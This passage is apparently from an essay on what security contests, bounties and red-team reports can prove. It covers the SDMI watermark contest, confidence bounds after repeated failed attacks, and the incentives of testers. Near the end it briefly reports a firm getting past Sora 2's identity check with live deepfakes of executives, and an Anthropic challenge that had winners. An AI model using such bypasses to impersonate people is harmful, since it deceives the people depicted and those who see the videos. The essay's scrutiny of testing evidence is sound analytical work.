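Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who can break into his house and steal a book. If nobody collects, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer. Or perhaps one got in and decided to come back when the house held something worth more than the prize. The second possibility is a particular problem for tools that protect valuable things, because a working attack may be worth far more to a criminal than any bounty.

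The music industry's contest in 2000 had several of these faults. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break four audio watermarks and two other technologies. It gave contestants about three weeks and offered up to $10,000. For each watermark, they received one clip in marked and unmarked versions, and a second marked clip from which they had to remove the watermark. SDMI didn't tell them how the watermarks worked.

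A team from Princeton, Rice University and the research centre Xerox PARC, led by Edward Felten, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. Collecting a prize required signing a confidentiality agreement, so the team gave up the money to publish. In April 2001, a music industry executive writing on SDMI's behalf warned the team that publication could expose it to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts breaking copy protection. The team withdrew its paper from a workshop that month.

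The industry later said that it never intended to sue. In June the researchers asked a court to confirm their right to publish, and they presented the paper in August. The court dismissed the case in November. The contest produced useful information about the watermarks that the public nearly didn't get to read. Such threats can also discourage other researchers from trying, and outsiders may then be unable to tell whether nobody could break the product or nobody tried.

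Schneier objects to badly designed contests and to the conclusions companies draw from them, but he accepts that a well-run contest can provide useful information. A bounty answers several of his objections if the company publishes the design and code, pays enough for the work involved, and lets participants publish whether or not they win. Having someone other than the company judge the entries also helps. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements prevent participants from publishing freely, though they may have safety benefits.

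Cryptographers have also made progress by competing without prizes. In 1997, NIST asked for proposals for a new standard cipher, which became AES. It published 15 candidate designs and invited anyone to attack them. The designers had good reason to look for flaws in one another's ciphers, and anyone could check their findings. This seems closer to what Schneier wanted, because the evidence was years of published analysis rather than an unclaimed prize.

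### What 300 failures can establish

Suppose a company reports that 300 attempts to break its tool all failed. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is

(1 − p)^300

The chance of 300 failures in a row is 5% when the true success rate, p, is about 1%, and lower when p is higher. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed at most about 1% of the time. For larger numbers of attempts, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

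| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even with a 1% limit on the success rate, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If the true rate were 1%, someone who made another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also can't support the tiny probabilities that cryptographers claim. Testers would need about 3 × 2^100 failed forgery attempts to support a figure of 2^-100 this way, which is more than anyone could ever carry out. The evidence for such a claim has to come from mathematics, though a successful forgery can refute it.

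The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 12 ideas, each tried 25 times, and repeating an idea always gives the same result. The company then has only 12 independent failures, and the limit rises from 1% to about 22%.

Differences in skill cause a larger problem. Suppose one person in a thousand knows enough to break the tool, and that person always succeeds. If 300 people chosen at random enter a contest, there is a 74% chance that none of them has the necessary skill and the contest ends without a winner, even though the tool offers no protection against a capable attacker. The success rate among entrants is therefore weak evidence of how likely someone who didn't enter would be to succeed.

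An attacker's success rate also changes as they learn from failures. Ryan's circuits could not fool Google's verifier until he found the right operation codes, and afterwards the same file would pass every time. Anthropic's public challenge had no winners after five days and four by the end of the week. Companies therefore give readers much better evidence by publishing the hours spent, the methods tried and the attackers' access than by publishing the number of failed attempts.

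### Who pays and who publishes

Developers who attack their own tools have the best access and can fix what they find, but they also decide what to publish. Their admissions of weakness are more convincing than their reports of success, because they have little reason to invent a weakness. For example, Solberg and Song both report that their systems rejected their own attempts to cheat, while Anthropic warns, according to Help Net Security, that FlashProve's code may not match its paper. Anthropic's warning goes against its own interests, so readers can mostly trust it.

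When a company hires an outside firm to verify its work, the company usually decides what the firm examines. Succinct contracted Nethermind to verify only the arithmetic and logic opcodes, and 40 of those 41 proofs held up. Succinct handled the other 21 opcodes itself, and 11 of those proofs held up. Memory instructions may be harder to verify, so the comparison doesn't prove that outsiders do better work. But the case shows how a narrow commission can lend credibility to a broader claim. Readers told that Succinct had verified all 62 opcodes "in collaboration with Nethermind Security" might have assumed that Nethermind vouched for all of them. Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) described the firm's first work for Succinct more modestly, as an "initial step".

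Commercial testing is now a large business. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) reports that Alice, which simulates attacks for laboratories including Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, has annual recurring revenue approaching $100 million. A firm like this relies on repeat business from the companies it tests, so it might be reluctant to embarrass them. But it also sells defences, so finding problems can bring in more work. An outsider who sees only the final report can't tell which incentive had more influence.

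Reality Defender sells software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people. In September 2025 it attacked the identity check meant to stop users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, from impersonating others. Khambholia writes in *Inside Reality Defender's AI Red Team* that the team got past the check within 24 hours using live deepfakes of chief executives and public figures, and that Reality Defender's own detector identified every instance. He says the purpose wasn't to expose a competitor's flaws, but the post ends by inviting readers to try the product.

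The successful bypass is much stronger evidence than the perfect detection rate. A bypass is evidence of a flaw whoever finds it, and OpenAI could check the claim against its own records. For the detection rate, Khambholia doesn't say how many deepfakes the team used. If there were ten, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. He also gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every video would have caught all the deepfakes too. Reality Defender also chose the deepfakes and may have trained its detector on similar ones. A fairer comparison would have a third party prepare both genuine and fake videos and run them through both systems.

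Users of a tool can also test it. The Ethereum Foundation wants to rely on zkVMs to secure its blockchain, so it has a strong reason to want accurate answers. But it had helped pay for the verification it later criticised, which gave it some reason to present the project as a success. Gunton's review is more credible because anyone can check it against the Lean code.

Researchers working on their own initiative have found many of the most serious flaws, including those in Nikon's signed photographs and Google's quantum proof. Some have a commercial interest, since OtterSec and Trail of Bits sell security reviews and a striking forgery is good advertising. That interest matters less when readers can check the result themselves, as they can by running the forged proof through Google's unpatched verifier. Publication also puts pressure on developers to fix their systems, although the six teams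 that OtterSec contacted took from days to months to do so.

Unpaid researchers have much less reason to publish when they fail. Someone who gives up after a month of trying to forge a proof has no forgery to show and no bounty to claim, so the attempt usually goes unrecorded. Outsiders then can't tell whether anyone tried.
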